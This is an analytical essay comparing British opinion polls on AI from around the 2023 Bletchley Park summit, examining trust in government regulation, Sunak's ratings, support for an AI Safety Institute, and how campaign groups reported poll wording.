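YouGov suggested that low expectations of companies and regulators might explain why so few people were optimistic about AI. This may be partly right, but even among the most optimistic, 58% lacked confidence in governments, while 50% were confident in the companies. Evidently some of them expected AI to turn out well without much help from regulators.

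The public's low confidence in the government extended beyond AI. YouGov's *How much, if at all, do you think the government has achieved* (2023), conducted on the same day and with the same sample size, found that 2% gave the most favourable answer about the government's achievements over the past year and 14% the next most favourable. Jarvis, writing for the left-wing site Left Foot Forward, reported that 77% thought the government had achieved "not very much" or "not much at all".

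In the survey of 28 to 30 October, YouGov also asked how well the government was handling 15 issues, not including AI. The share who said "very well" or "fairly well" ranged from 10% for immigration to 47% for terrorism, with the NHS at 12% and housing at 15%. The comparison with AI is loose because these questions were about current performance, but 14% would have put AI near the bottom of the list.

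### How 14% and 38% can both be right

Savanta's respondents were much more trusting. According to PoliticsHome, 38% trusted the government to develop policies to mitigate AI's risks and 51% did not, while 40% trusted it to make sure that the UK benefited from AI's opportunities and 48% did not.

Savanta's 38% is nearly three times YouGov's 14%, and sampling error can't explain a gap that large between two polls of more than 2,000 people. The "don't know" answers can't explain it either, since 14% gave no opinion to YouGov and about 11% to Savanta. Savanta may have interviewed people after Sunak's speech, but a speech that nearly tripled trust in the government on AI would probably have raised its general ratings too, and these stayed flat. The remaining explanation is a difference in the questions the two polls asked.

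One difference between the polls is which governments they asked about. Savanta asked about the UK government, which most people would take to mean the one in office, while YouGov asked about current and future governments together. Suppose 38% of people trusted a Conservative government on AI, 38% trusted a Labour one, and only 14% trusted both. Of the same people, 38% would then say they trusted the government in office, but only 14% might say they trusted current and future governments.

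Those numbers are invented, but trust in government on AI can depend on who is in power. Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025) reports a Survation poll of 1,072 British adults, published in January 2025, when Starmer was prime minister. It found that 62% of Labour voters trusted him to ensure that AI benefited society as a whole, but only 19% of Conservative voters did. Asking about both parties' governments at once would hide a divide like this, which may be why YouGov found so little difference between the parties. This explanation would be much stronger if most of Savanta's 38% were Conservatives, but PoliticsHome did not report the trust figures by party.

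The polls also asked about different tasks. YouGov asked about regulating AI *effectively*, whereas PoliticsHome described Savanta's question as one about developing policies to mitigate risks. Trusting a government to produce a policy is easier than believing the policy will work, especially if the companies concerned are mostly American.

Different answer scales probably also contributed to the gap between the two polls. YouGov counted people with "not very much" confidence as lacking confidence, but some of them might have said they trusted the government if Savanta offered a mild answer such as "trust somewhat". If just over half of the 43% who chose "not very much" had done so, the gap would have disappeared. PoliticsHome did not publish Savanta's answer options, so this is only a guess.

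Finally, the surrounding questions may have affected the answers. Savanta's poll also covered the summit, its guest list and the benefits of AI, so its respondents may have just read about the government doing something. YouGov (2023) published two other questions that day, one on the government's achievements and one on workplace romances. If the achievements question came before the AI question, many people had just said that the government had achieved very little. Neither the YouGov results nor the PoliticsHome article gives the order of the questions, so it is unclear how much the order mattered.

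Only an experiment that gave different versions to random halves of one sample could have shown how much each difference contributed. But another poll from that week suggests that Savanta's result was not a fluke. Middleton and Innes's *AI-pocalypse?* reported polling by Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour Party, in which 39% trusted central government with their data and 53% had little or no trust in it. These figures are almost the same as Savanta's, although looking after data is a different task from managing AI's risks.

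A reasonable estimate is therefore that about four in ten people gave the Sunak government some credit on AI. YouGov's 14% is a better estimate of how many positively expected British regulation to work, whichever party was in power.

### Regulating AI and using it

When Ipsos asked in September 2023 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 60% said it was doing too little, 13% said the right amount and 3% too much, while 24% didn't know. A majority, 59%, thought UK regulation was developing more slowly than the technology.

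Saying "too little" is a complaint about the amount of regulation, not necessarily a sign of distrust. A person with no faith at all in the government's ability to regulate would have little reason to ask for more regulation. Still, if the Ipsos and YouGov samples both represented the same public, at least 33% of people (60% plus 73%, minus 100%) wanted more regulation while doubting that it would work. They may have thought that weak rules were better than leaving the companies to themselves.

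In March 2024, while Sunak was still in office, Ipsos asked how much people trusted various bodies to *use* AI. Only 28% or 30% trusted the UK government a great deal or a fair amount, depending on whether Ipsos asked about using AI responsibly or safely. About two-thirds had little or no trust. The government came last of the six bodies, behind local councils (36%), the police (43% or 44%) and schools (just over half). Hospitals did best, at around 60%. Ipsos's commentary describes the results as the views of the public, but the chart gives the base as 2,506 adults in work, so the figures may leave out retired people, among others.

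To regulate AI, the government must set rules for other organisations, check that they comply and penalise them if they don't. This requires technical expertise and enough power to influence companies such as OpenAI and Google. The government can also use AI in its own work, for instance to decide who is entitled to benefits. In the September 2023 Ipsos survey, 22% of respondents were comfortable with AI making that decision and 54% were uncomfortable. They may be worried about errors, privacy or unfair treatment by the state, which have little to do with testing a new model for dangerous capabilities.

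A person could easily trust the government to regulate AI but not to use it, or the reverse. Someone whose benefit claim was wrongly refused, for example, might want strict rules for AI companies and no AI in the benefits office. The summit was about the safety of companies' models, so the Ipsos figures on government use of AI are a weaker guide to public reactions to the summit than the YouGov or Savanta figures.

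| Poll | Trust or confidence in | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2023 | Current and future governments to regulate AI effectively | 14% | 73% |
| Savanta for PoliticsHome, published in summit week | The government to mitigate AI's risks | 38% | 51% |
| Savanta for PoliticsHome, published in summit week | The government to secure AI's benefits | 40% | 48% |
| Labour Together, in Middleton and Innes | Central government with people's data | 39% | 53% |
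| Ipsos, March 2024 | The government to use AI responsibly or safely | 28–30% | 65–66% |
| Survation for the Autonomy Institute, January 2025 | Starmer to ensure AI benefits society | 35% | 55% |

### Sunak's own ratings

Starmer is the only prime minister in that table. No pollster appears to have published a question on how Sunak was handling AI, or on whether people preferred him or Starmer to be in charge of it. The evidence on trust and AI from that autumn is therefore about governments rather than Sunak personally.

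In a survey on 11 to 13 November, YouGov (2023) asked whether a Labour government led by Starmer or a Conservative one led by Sunak would be better at particular tasks. Labour led by 33% to 13% on helping people get onto the housing ladder, and by 27% to 25% on managing the economy. The tasks do not appear to have included AI.

Sunak was already unpopular when the summit began, just after his first year as prime minister. Mahmood, also writing for Left Foot Forward, reported YouGov figures showing that 1% thought he had been a "great" prime minister and 10% a "good" one. The share who called him competent had fallen 16 points in a year, to 34%.

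If the summit had improved Sunak's standing, his general ratings might have risen in November. Several pollsters asked the same questions before and after it. YouGov's surveys of late October and mid-November are the best pair, since they were taken shortly before and after the summit and the later one ended on 13 November, the day of his cabinet reshuffle. Ipsos' *UK Political Pulse* (2023) measured favourability online just before the summit, and Ipsos measured it again in late November. Ipsos' *November 2023 Political Monitor* (2023) covers a telephone poll that began on the summit's first day. The polling company WeThink ran a weekly tracker. Its *Voters worried deep fakes and AI could play major role at next election* (2023) gives an October reading, and Underwood's *Voters don't expect PM to make it to the next election* (2023) reports one from November.

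| Measure | Before the summit | During or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the government's record (YouGov) | 15% (28–30 October) | 14% (11–13 November) |
| Would never consider voting Conservative (YouGov) | 41% (28–30 October) | 41% (11–13 November) |
| Favourable to Sunak (Ipsos, online) | 22% (27–30 October) | 24% (24–27 November) |
| Satisfied with Sunak (Ipsos, telephone) | 26% (October) | 21% (1–8 November) |
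| Would vote Conservative (Ipsos, telephone) | 24% (October) | 25% (1–8 November) |
| Approve of Sunak (WeThink, in Underwood) | 31% (12–13 October) | 25% (16–17 November) |

None of these polls found a clear improvement. The 2-point rise in favourability is within the 3-to-4-point margin of error for the difference between two samples of that size. Conservative support hardly moved.

Two of the measures fell by more than chance would usually produce. Satisfaction with Sunak dropped by 5 points in the Ipsos telephone poll, but stayed about the same among Conservative supporters (61% in October, 62% in November). WeThink's approval figure dropped by 6 points, though that tracker could move a lot from week to week. Starmer's approval had jumped by 8 points in a week in its October wave.

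Other news could also explain a fall. The war in Gaza continued throughout. In the week of WeThink's November poll, Sunak dismissed his Home Secretary, appointed the former prime minister David Cameron as Foreign Secretary, and lost a Supreme Court case over his plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Sunak's net approval (approval minus disapproval) fell by 5 points that week, to −24. But it had been −13 in mid-October, so about half of the decline came before the reshuffle.

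Ipsos' *Political polling* (2023) found on 13 and 14 November that 22% considered Sunak a strong leader and 55% a weak one. The reshuffle was dominating political news at the time, so this poll would be a poor measure of any effect of the summit. In December, Reuters' *UK Prime Minister Sunak's favourability hits all-time low* (2023) reported a YouGov poll in which 70% had an unfavourable opinion of him. His net rating had dropped by 10 points since late November, too late to be a likely reaction to the summit.

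A small effect could still have gone undetected. If 40% of people had noticed the summit and one in 20 of them had begun to approve of Sunak because of it, his approval would have risen by 2 points. That is too small a change to distinguish from chance in any of these polls, even if nothing else had happened that month.

### The conversation with Musk

Sunak's Lancaster House conversation with Musk drew criticism before it took place. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* quoted experts who also called the plan "undemocratic". Moore (2023) joked in his Independent column, *When Rishi met Elon*, that Sunak was after a job in the technology industry. The column appeared at 6.30pm on 2 November, before the conversation was due to appear on X.

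Labour made the same accusation afterwards. The Asia Business Daily's *Looking for a Job After Retirement?*, citing the Guardian, quoted the shadow science secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying Sunak had been "distracted, keeping one eye on his future job". A New Statesman reporter who was in the room described a "fawning, softball interview" where journalists sat in the back rows and could not ask questions.

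Even Gill, who thought the summit had gone well for Sunak, found the conversation "oddly deferential". He noted that Sunak had not challenged Musk's predictions that work would become optional and that AI would replace human friendship. He thought some people might think the interview devalued the office of prime minister.

These are the views of politicians, journalists and policy experts, some of whom had political reasons to criticise Sunak. There appears to be no poll on how the public reacted, or on how many people watched. The New European nevertheless ran the headline *Sunak’s toadying interview with Elon Musk has damaged what remains of his reputation*, though it conceded in the article that he had been having "a pretty good few days" until then.

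The Ipsos telephone poll offers some support for that headline, since satisfaction with Sunak was down and most of the fieldwork days came after the conversation. But the comparison was with October, so the fall could have begun before Musk arrived. The YouGov surveys cover a shorter period around the conversation, and approval of the government moved by only a point, although YouGov asked about the government rather than Sunak. To measure the damage from the conversation, a pollster would have needed to compare people who had seen it with similar people who hadn't, preferably using ratings both groups had given beforehand.

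## The government's own survey on AI testing and a safety institute

In a survey for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, few Britons were confident that governments could regulate AI effectively, but most liked the idea of a government-backed safety institute. Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults online between 9 and 13 October 2023, and slightly more people in each of eight other countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The government published the results on 27 October, the day after Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute.

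In the UK, 76% agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, and 62% supported a government-backed institute to evaluate it. The margins of error are about 2.5 and 3 percentage points, respectively. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that only 6% disagreed with testing by independent experts. The other 18% had no firm view.

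| Question | UK | United States | All nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts should test powerful AI | 76% agree, 6% disagree | 73% agree, 7% disagree | 59% (Japan) to 76% (UK and Singapore) agree |
| Support a government-backed safety institute | 62% | 52% | 51% (Japan) to 65% (Italy) |
| AI has more risks or more benefits | 48% risks, 38% benefits | 49% risks, 34% benefits | Risks ahead in six, benefits in three |
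| Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Between 40% and 56% agree | Between 40% and 56% agree | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) agree |

The UK shared first place on testing. It was 3 points behind Italy on the institute, which is within the margin of error for samples of this size. Americans were almost as keen on testing as Britons, but their support for the institute was 10 points lower. The government's involvement may have put off more people in the United States. These rankings need some caution, though, because they may partly reflect how readily people in each country agree with a pollster.

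### Risks, benefits and extinction

Among Britons, 48% thought AI had more risks than benefits, while 38% thought the reverse. The first view was also more common in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, and the second was more common in Italy, Singapore and South Korea.

How Britons split between seeing more risks and more benefits in AI depends on the answers a survey offers. As Dreksler and colleagues point out, 43% chose "equal" when the Office for National Statistics offered that option in 2023, while 28% said there were more risks and 14% more benefits. Among people who chose either risks or benefits, 67% chose risks in that survey and 56% in Deltapoll's. Many people with mixed feelings apparently leaned towards benefits when Deltapoll asked them to choose.

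Deltapoll also asked about three dangers related to the summit's agenda: cyberattacks using AI, biological weapons designed with its help, and humans losing control of it. In "nearly all" of the nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about these. The government did not name the exceptions in its summary, so it is likely but not certain that most British respondents were worried.

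Worrying about a danger also doesn't mean ranking it above others. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's tracker that August, 34% of UK adults chose loss of control from among several risks.

The extinction question used a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier in 2023. Sunak quoted it in his Royal Society speech as saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The government's summary of the survey leaves out the words "from AI". If Deltapoll's question left them out too, some people may have agreed simply because they were against human extinction, although only about half agreed, which seems low for a question worded that way.

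No more than 13% of respondents in any country disagreed with the statement. Since at most 56% agreed, at least 31% of British respondents must have had no opinion or chosen a middle answer on what Sunak presented as the most extreme danger from AI.

American polls from the same year suggest that answers to this question are not very stable. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) includes two online polls that used the full statement. YouGov found 55% agreement in June 2023. In July, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution on AI, found 70%. American opinion is unlikely to have moved by 15 points in seven weeks, so the difference probably came from the samples (the second poll covered only voters) or the surrounding questions.

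People can also agree with the statement while thinking extinction is unlikely. In September 2023, 19% of UK adults told Ipsos that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 54% said it was unlikely.

### Support before the announcement

Deltapoll finished its interviews 13 days before Sunak announced the institute, so the 62% cannot be a reaction to his speech. It measures what people thought of the idea when a pollster described it, before it was linked to Sunak. The announcement could have increased support by making the plan more concrete, or reduced it among people who disliked Sunak, just as trust in Starmer on AI later divided along party lines.

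The day after the speech, the UK Government cited the figure in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release mainly about the companies. The release said that 62% of Britons surveyed backed "the idea" of a government-backed institute. This was a fair description, but readers could easily have taken it as support for the body Sunak had just announced.

Respondents may not have had a British institute in mind. Dreksler and colleagues say the question was about an "international government-backed" institute, while the government's summary does not include the word "international". Their version is plausible because Deltapoll asked the same question in Italy and Japan, where asking about a new British government body would have made little sense.

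The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called the institute that Britain launched at the summit a "global hub" and listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. But the institute was a British government body, built out of the Frontier AI Taskforce that ministers had set up earlier that year. Someone who wanted several governments to run an institute together might have been happy with a British one as a start, or might have thought one country shouldn't do the job alone.

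The 76% who wanted independent experts to test AI also cannot all be counted as supporters of Sunak's plan. Most of the public seems to have agreed with him that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". His institute would be independent of the companies, though not of ministers. But he also said that companies had "trusted the UK" with access to their models, which implies that they could refuse. Respondents who said that powerful AI should be tested may well have assumed that companies would have no choice.

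### How much the wording could have inflated support

Deltapoll's question on testing mentioned disagreeing as well as agreeing, but acquiescence bias probably still added something to the 76%.

In the same survey, 42% of UK adults said they trusted technology companies to ensure that the AI they developed was safe, and 50% did not. At least 18% must therefore have trusted the companies and also wanted independent experts to test their products. These views are consistent, since people can trust a restaurant and still want hygiene inspections. But some of that 18% may simply tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

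However, at least 14% of respondents wanted independent testing but did not say they supported the institute. If people had been agreeing out of habit, the levels of support for the two should have been closer.

The word "powerful" probably helped too, because it makes AI sound more dangerous. Some people might have taken it to mean a system much more capable than any human, and others the chatbot on their phone. In the 2024 poll published by ITIF, 40% of UK adults did not know that leading AI labs were trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. It is hard to say what such people would have pictured when Deltapoll asked about powerful AI.

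A less obvious problem is the phrase "to ensure it is safe", which suggests that testing can guarantee safety. In its press release, the UK Government acknowledged long-standing technical problems with safety evaluations and said that the industry had not yet established best practices for frontier AI. A more realistic question would have described experts who could find some dangers but might miss others. That wording would probably have received less support, though it seems unlikely that many people would have preferred no testing.

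Deltapoll's question, as the government summarised it, also did not mention any drawbacks of testing. Testing could delay useful products, and a public institute needs public money. Dreksler and colleagues note that surveys on AI policy rarely present such trade-offs.

Two American polls from July 2023, both listed by AI Impacts, give some idea of how hearing opposing arguments affects support for AI testing. Ipsos asked a plain question about companies committing to internal and external security testing before releasing AI, and found 77% in favour and 14% against. The YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute first gave short arguments for and against, then asked whether developers should have to demonstrate that advanced models were safe before releasing them. In that poll, 65% supported the requirement and 11% opposed it.

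The second policy was stricter, so the counterargument may not account for the whole 12-point difference. Even so, nearly two-thirds were in favour after hearing it, and opposition was no higher than in the Ipsos poll. If Britons had responded similarly to a counterargument, support for independent testing would have fallen to between 60% and 70%.

British polls that ask people to weigh trade-offs have mixed results. People put safety ahead of economic opportunity in Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, but split almost evenly when Public First asked them to weigh responsible development against technological leadership. Deltapoll's 76% does not measure how many people would accept testing if it meant falling behind other countries.

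### A client with a policy to launch

Deltapoll conducted the survey less than a month before the government launched its institute, but the key findings do not compare an institute with a regulator that had legal powers. A regulator was the most relevant alternative because Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate, and Labour was about to call for tougher rules. People who wanted a regulator would often have supported an institute if it was the only option given, so some of the 62% may have wanted more than the government was offering. ControlAI's poll, conducted the following week, had the opposite slant and tested much stricter policies.

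Surveys by other organisations suggest that there was demand for a regulator. In a 2022 survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, only 30% of people in the UK agreed that existing safeguards were enough to make AI safe. Another, from the end of that year, asked who should be *most* responsible for ensuring that AI was used safely, and 41% chose an independent regulator, while 23% chose international standards bodies. Since people had to choose between bodies, acquiescence can't explain the result.

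The research organisation NatCen produced similar evidence a year after the summit. It surveyed a random-probability panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024 and found that 58% wanted an independent regulator to ensure that AI was used safely. Unlike Deltapoll, NatCen also interviewed people by telephone and still found majority support for independent oversight, although it asked about a regulator rather than an institute.

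The result on independent testing holds despite all of these problems. Support and opposition would have been equal only if 35% of the sample had told Deltapoll they supported testing while actually opposing it. Biased wording can change many answers, but an effect that large is implausible for a proposal that only 6% rejected.

Support for the institute is less secure. It is possible that 12% of the sample said yes only because of the question's wording, and without them there would be no majority. Supporters would probably still have outnumbered opponents, because some of that 12% would have had no opinion rather than opposing the institute. The government could reasonably claim that the public broadly favoured an institute in October 2023, but it had much less basis for claiming that people preferred one to legislation.

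### Trust in whoever runs the institute

Deltapoll also asked whom people would trust with overall responsibility for ensuring that AI is safe. According to the UK Government, an AI safety institute was the most popular choice in seven of the nine countries, "often by some distance". The press release did not list the seven countries or the share of people who chose an institute. Because respondents had several bodies to choose from, an institute could have come first with well under half of the answers.

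People may have preferred an institute partly because it sounded less political than a government. Dreksler and colleagues report that trust in many other bodies, including governments, was as low as trust in technology companies or lower. If no more than 42% of Britons trusted the government, at least 20% supported a government-backed institute without trusting the government. They may have trusted the institute more because they expected scientists to run it, just as people often trust a public hospital more than the health secretary.

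Deltapoll's 42% for technology companies is more than twice the 18% that YouGov found on 26 October. Savanta and YouGov had a similar gap on trust in the government, and different questions and answer scales probably explain much of this gap too.

None of the survey's key findings is about the summit itself. They do not cover whether people had heard of it, approved of it, or trusted Sunak's government to run it well.

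## Polls commissioned by campaigners and think tanks

Three polls from outside government became part of the argument over the summit. The campaign group ControlAI used one to press for much tighter limits on advanced AI than ministers were considering. The think tank Labour Together used another to argue that ministers were focusing on the wrong dangers. The third came from Luminate, a philanthropic foundation that funds work on technology and democracy, and a New Statesman column cited it to suggest that Labour's policy suited voters better than Sunak's.

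| Commissioner | Pollster | Fieldwork | Sample | Wording given with the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | YouGov | 18–19 October 2023 | British voters, number not given | Short phrases |
| Labour Together, in Middleton and Innes | Not named | Not given, published during the summit | Not given | Some answer options |
| Luminate, in Hayward | Survation | Not given, cited on 2 November | Not given | Both answer options |

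These accounts omitted sample sizes, so readers could not work out the margins of error. Readers also could not tell whether people answered the second and third polls before or after Sunak's speech on 26 October.

### ControlAI and superhuman AI

ControlAI published its results on 25 October, a week before the summit. The table shows the main results, and its last column is the remainder after subtracting support and opposition.

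| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Set up a global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Prevent AI from rapidly gaining superhuman abilities | 74% | Not given | Not given |
| Regulate the creation of AI models as well as their use | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| Limit AI models that nobody yet understands | 69% | 11% | 20% |
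| Ban smarter-than-human AI by international treaty | 60% | Not given | Not given |
| Slow down the increase in AI's capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |

A majority supported every proposal, but the size of the majority varied a lot. The most popular proposal was a ban on deepfakes, which addresses an existing harm and would take nothing away from most people. The least popular was slowing AI down, perhaps because it most clearly meant giving something up. A quarter of the sample opposed it, more than twice the share that opposed any other proposal for which ControlAI gave a figure.

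Some of the summary's numbers look wrong at first. It reports that 78% of the whole sample supported a global watchdog, but also that 85% of Remain voters and 81% of Leave voters did. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so the sample must have included a third group: people who did not vote in the referendum or could not remember how they had voted. Another poll from the same week shows how large this group can be. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,745 adults in Great Britain from 21 to 23 October, of whom 681 had voted Remain and 651 Leave. That leaves about 24% in neither group. If ControlAI's sample had a similar make-up, and $x$ is support in the third group, then

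$$0.39\times 85\% + 0.37\times 81\% + 0.24\,x = 78\%$$

which gives an $x$ of about 62%. That is plausible, since people who don't vote are also more likely to tell pollsters that they don't know. The figures for the treaty (60% overall, 60% of Remain voters and 69% of Leave voters) work in the same way, with support of about 46% in the third group. So the numbers are probably right, but "voters" is probably the wrong word for the people who gave them. The poll seems to have covered adults in general.

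The summary also contains two slips. It dates the EU referendum to 2017 instead of 2016. It also gives the share with "much or little trust" in technology chief executives as 12%, but reports that around 80% of each main party's voters had "little to no trust" in them. The 12% presumably had a lot or a fair amount of trust. Neither slip affects the main results.

ControlAI took the Remain and Leave figures as a sign that support for international rules depended little on views about the EU. That is a fair reading of the watchdog results, but support for the treaty was 9 points higher among Leave voters than Remain voters, a larger gap than chance would usually produce between two groups of about 650. Age may partly explain the gap, since Leave voters are older on average and concern about AI rose with age in Labour Together's poll.

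### What happened to the wording

The 74% is the figure most likely to mislead. ControlAI described the proposal as preventing AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities, and the figure's meaning depends on that word. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* quotes a very similar American question about "Preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities". Someone who would welcome superhuman AI after 30 years of careful testing could agree with either version. In the British poll, support for preventing superhuman AI altogether was 14 points lower, at 60%.

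The word soon disappeared from accounts of the poll. In *Taking control*, a policy paper aimed at the summit, Miotti (2023) of the campaign group ControlAI reported that 74% thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities", with no mention of speed. Another campaign group's newsletter, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), went further and said that 74% considered it "crucial" to stop AI exceeding human capabilities. It also described public support for strict rules as growing, which a single poll cannot show.

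Miotti used the poll to back three policies. The first was a multinational institution that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most powerful AI. The second was a global cap on the computing power used to train any other model, set at $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, which he described as roughly the size of ChatGPT. The third would make companies prove that a dangerous system was safe before they built it. He wrote that these proposals had "strong support among the British and American public" and cited five percentages. Only the paper's appendix makes clear that three came from American polls and two from the British one.

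The British results give these policies weaker support than that. A watchdog that regulates companies is a much milder idea than an institution that takes over frontier AI development from them. None of the results in ControlAI's summary concerns a cap on computing power. The closest results are that 74% wanted companies to register large training runs and 70% thought the government should have the power to block a model's release. A company could comply with both rules while training a model far above Miotti's cap.

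It is also unclear what people thought they were banning. An American poll by Axios and Morning Consult, listed by AI Impacts, found that 34% thought humans were smarter than AI, 22% thought AI was smarter and 16% thought they were equally smart. If Britons held similar views, perhaps a fifth of those asked about a treaty on smarter-than-human AI believed that such AI already existed. Some of them may have wanted to ban the chatbots of 2023, which ControlAI was not proposing to do.

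### Whether ControlAI's majorities were real

These problems affect how to interpret the poll more than whether its majorities existed. American polls found much the same pattern. According to PauseAI, the AI Policy Institute found that 70% supported and 14% opposed preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities, while 49% supported and 20% opposed a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. Americans, like Britons, were noticeably less supportive of a ban than of preventing rapid development.

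ControlAI's finding that 57% supported slowing down and 24% opposed it also looks reasonable beside American results on pausing AI research. The research organisation Rethink Priorities showed people messages for and against a pause before asking about it, and still found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. Support for the British proposal might therefore not have been much lower if respondents had heard arguments against it.

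The exact percentages are less reliable. AI Impacts lists two American YouGov polls on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, one with 56% support and the other with 80%. In the first, 24% of respondents gave no opinion, compared with almost none in the second. Among those with an opinion, support was about 74% and 81% respectively, which removes most of the gap. To its credit, ControlAI kept undecided respondents in its totals. Leaving them out would have raised support for slowing down from 57% to 70%.

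YouGov polled 2,344 UK adults for ControlAI again on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% supported halting the quick development of superintelligence and 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Support for a halt was 1 point lower than in October 2023, and support for a prohibition was unchanged. The wording was not identical, but the close agreement makes it unlikely that the first poll was a fluke. The results also show no sign of the growing support that campaigners had described before the summit.

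### Labour Together and everyday harms

Middleton and Innes published their article while delegates were at Bletchley Park. They thought the summit was spending too much time on extreme risks and too little on what technology was already doing to people in Britain. ControlAI, by contrast, wanted the summit to go much further on extreme risks.

The paper relied mainly on a ranking of voters' concerns about AI. Misinformation came first, with 82% of voters concerned about it, followed by job losses (73%) and the use of AI to monitor or control people at work (72%). "Existential risk" came fourth. The paper concluded that Sunak's approach might produce headlines but avoided "what really concerns voters". It noted that the government's white paper had acknowledged these everyday risks earlier in the year, and accused ministers of keeping "their blinkers on" once world leaders had gathered.

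The article gives no percentage for existential risk, though its argument depends heavily on that figure. Since existential risk came fourth, the figure was no higher than 72%. If it was 70%, a large majority was worried about existential risk and the order of the top four hardly matters, but if it was 35%, voters saw it as a much smaller concern and the think tank had a strong case. It also omits the number of risks on the list, so fourth place could be near the bottom of a list of five or near the top of a list of 15.

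In a YouGov survey from the week of the summit, 50% said AI first made them think of everyday matters such as jobs and society, while 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival. YouGov noted that the Trades Union Congress had warned Sunak that week about "here and now" threats to jobs.

The worry about jobs has also lasted. King's College London's more recent *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* found that 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses. But people may worry more about the country than about their own lives. A review of opinion research by Brookings, an American think tank, found that more people in the United States and the UK worry about AI's effect on employment overall than on their own livelihoods. Labour Together's 73% could therefore easily include people in secure jobs.

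The article's other main claim was that attitudes "flip" when people hear "AI" instead of "technology". When asked about new technologies, 53% saw more opportunity than risk and 10% saw more risk. When asked about AI, 11% were more excited than concerned and 46% were more concerned. But the wording of the questions also differed, and a person can see more opportunity than risk in something and still feel more concerned than excited about it. The change in wording could have made the flip look larger than it was, though it can't explain the whole difference, since Ipsos had asked about the opportunities and risks of AI that September and also found more people choosing risk.

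Labour Together also asked about particular uses of AI in public services, and most were popular. For example, 69% supported using it to help hospitals predict admissions and manage beds, and 65% to uncover benefit fraud. Middleton and Innes wanted the next government to concentrate on uses like these, digital skills and better protection of people's data. Their proposals were as much a programme for a future Labour government as a criticism of the summit, and the poll's questions were well suited to supporting that programme.

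The charge that ministers ignored everyday harms was partly right, because they had deliberately left misinformation and mass automation off the summit's agenda. But Sunak said in his speech that the AI Safety Institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as Research Live's *Ada Lovelace Institute publishes AI evidence review* reported. His examples did not include job losses or surveillance at work, which were second and third on Labour Together's list.

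### Luminate and Labour's policy

On the morning of 2 November, Labour announced a plan to make companies report to a regulator before training highly capable models. Hayward argued in the New Statesman that day that the plan suited the public mood better than Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation. He compared waiting to see how AI developed with the failure to regulate social media companies in the 2010s and reckless banks in the 2000s.

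His only polling evidence was one result from Survation's poll for Luminate, in which 71% of people thought technology companies should "prioritise quality and safety, even if it takes longer" and 12% thought they should pursue "rapid innovation, even if it involves taking risks". The remaining 17% chose neither.

Both options mention a drawback, which makes this a better question than one that asks only whether safety is important. The drawbacks aren't equally serious, though. Waiting longer for a product is a nuisance, while "taking risks" could mean almost anything, including risks to the person answering. The first option also includes "quality", which almost everyone wants. When Public First later offered a harder choice, between responsible development and technological leadership, support for caution was much lower and the public split almost evenly.

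Survation's question was also about how companies should behave, whereas Labour and the Conservatives disagreed about what the government should do. Sunak could have agreed with the 71% that companies should take their time, since he differed from Labour mainly in thinking it was too early to write this into law. Those respondents could have preferred either approach, or trusted companies to take their time without new rules.

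ControlAI's poll contains much better evidence for Labour's policy, although Hayward did not cite it. It found that 74% supported and 8% opposed a requirement to register large training runs, which was close to Labour's proposal. Few people can have known what a training run was, but the question at least describes a legal duty on companies. ControlAI also found that 63% of Conservative voters and 73% of Labour voters considered AI an important issue for public policy. Labour therefore had little reason to fear that tougher rules would put off former Conservative voters.

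Hayward expected the cost of living and the economy to dominate politics for the next year. He did not claim that the policy's popularity would win votes, only that "those who are listening" might prefer Labour's caution, and he noted that the details of Labour's plan "remain obscure". Few people were probably listening, since AI rarely appeared among the country's most important issues that autumn.

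Labour won the general election in July 2024 and soon faced the same criticism. UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands off approach, survey finds* (2025) reported that the government was still taking a wait-and-see approach to AI laws by early 2025. The survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% of the public would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it. BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* noted that Labour had promised tougher laws before the election but put more weight on economic growth once in power. TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* covered ControlAI's second poll in February 2025. The gap that Hayward saw between voters and Sunak seems to have had less to do with Sunak himself than with being in government.

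### Wanting limits and worrying about jobs

The public alarmed by superhuman AI in ControlAI's polling and the public preoccupied with fake news and redundancy in Labour Together's must largely have overlapped. If the two samples represented the same population, at least 56% of it (74% plus 82%, minus 100%) wanted to prevent a rapid move to superhuman AI and was also concerned about misinformation.

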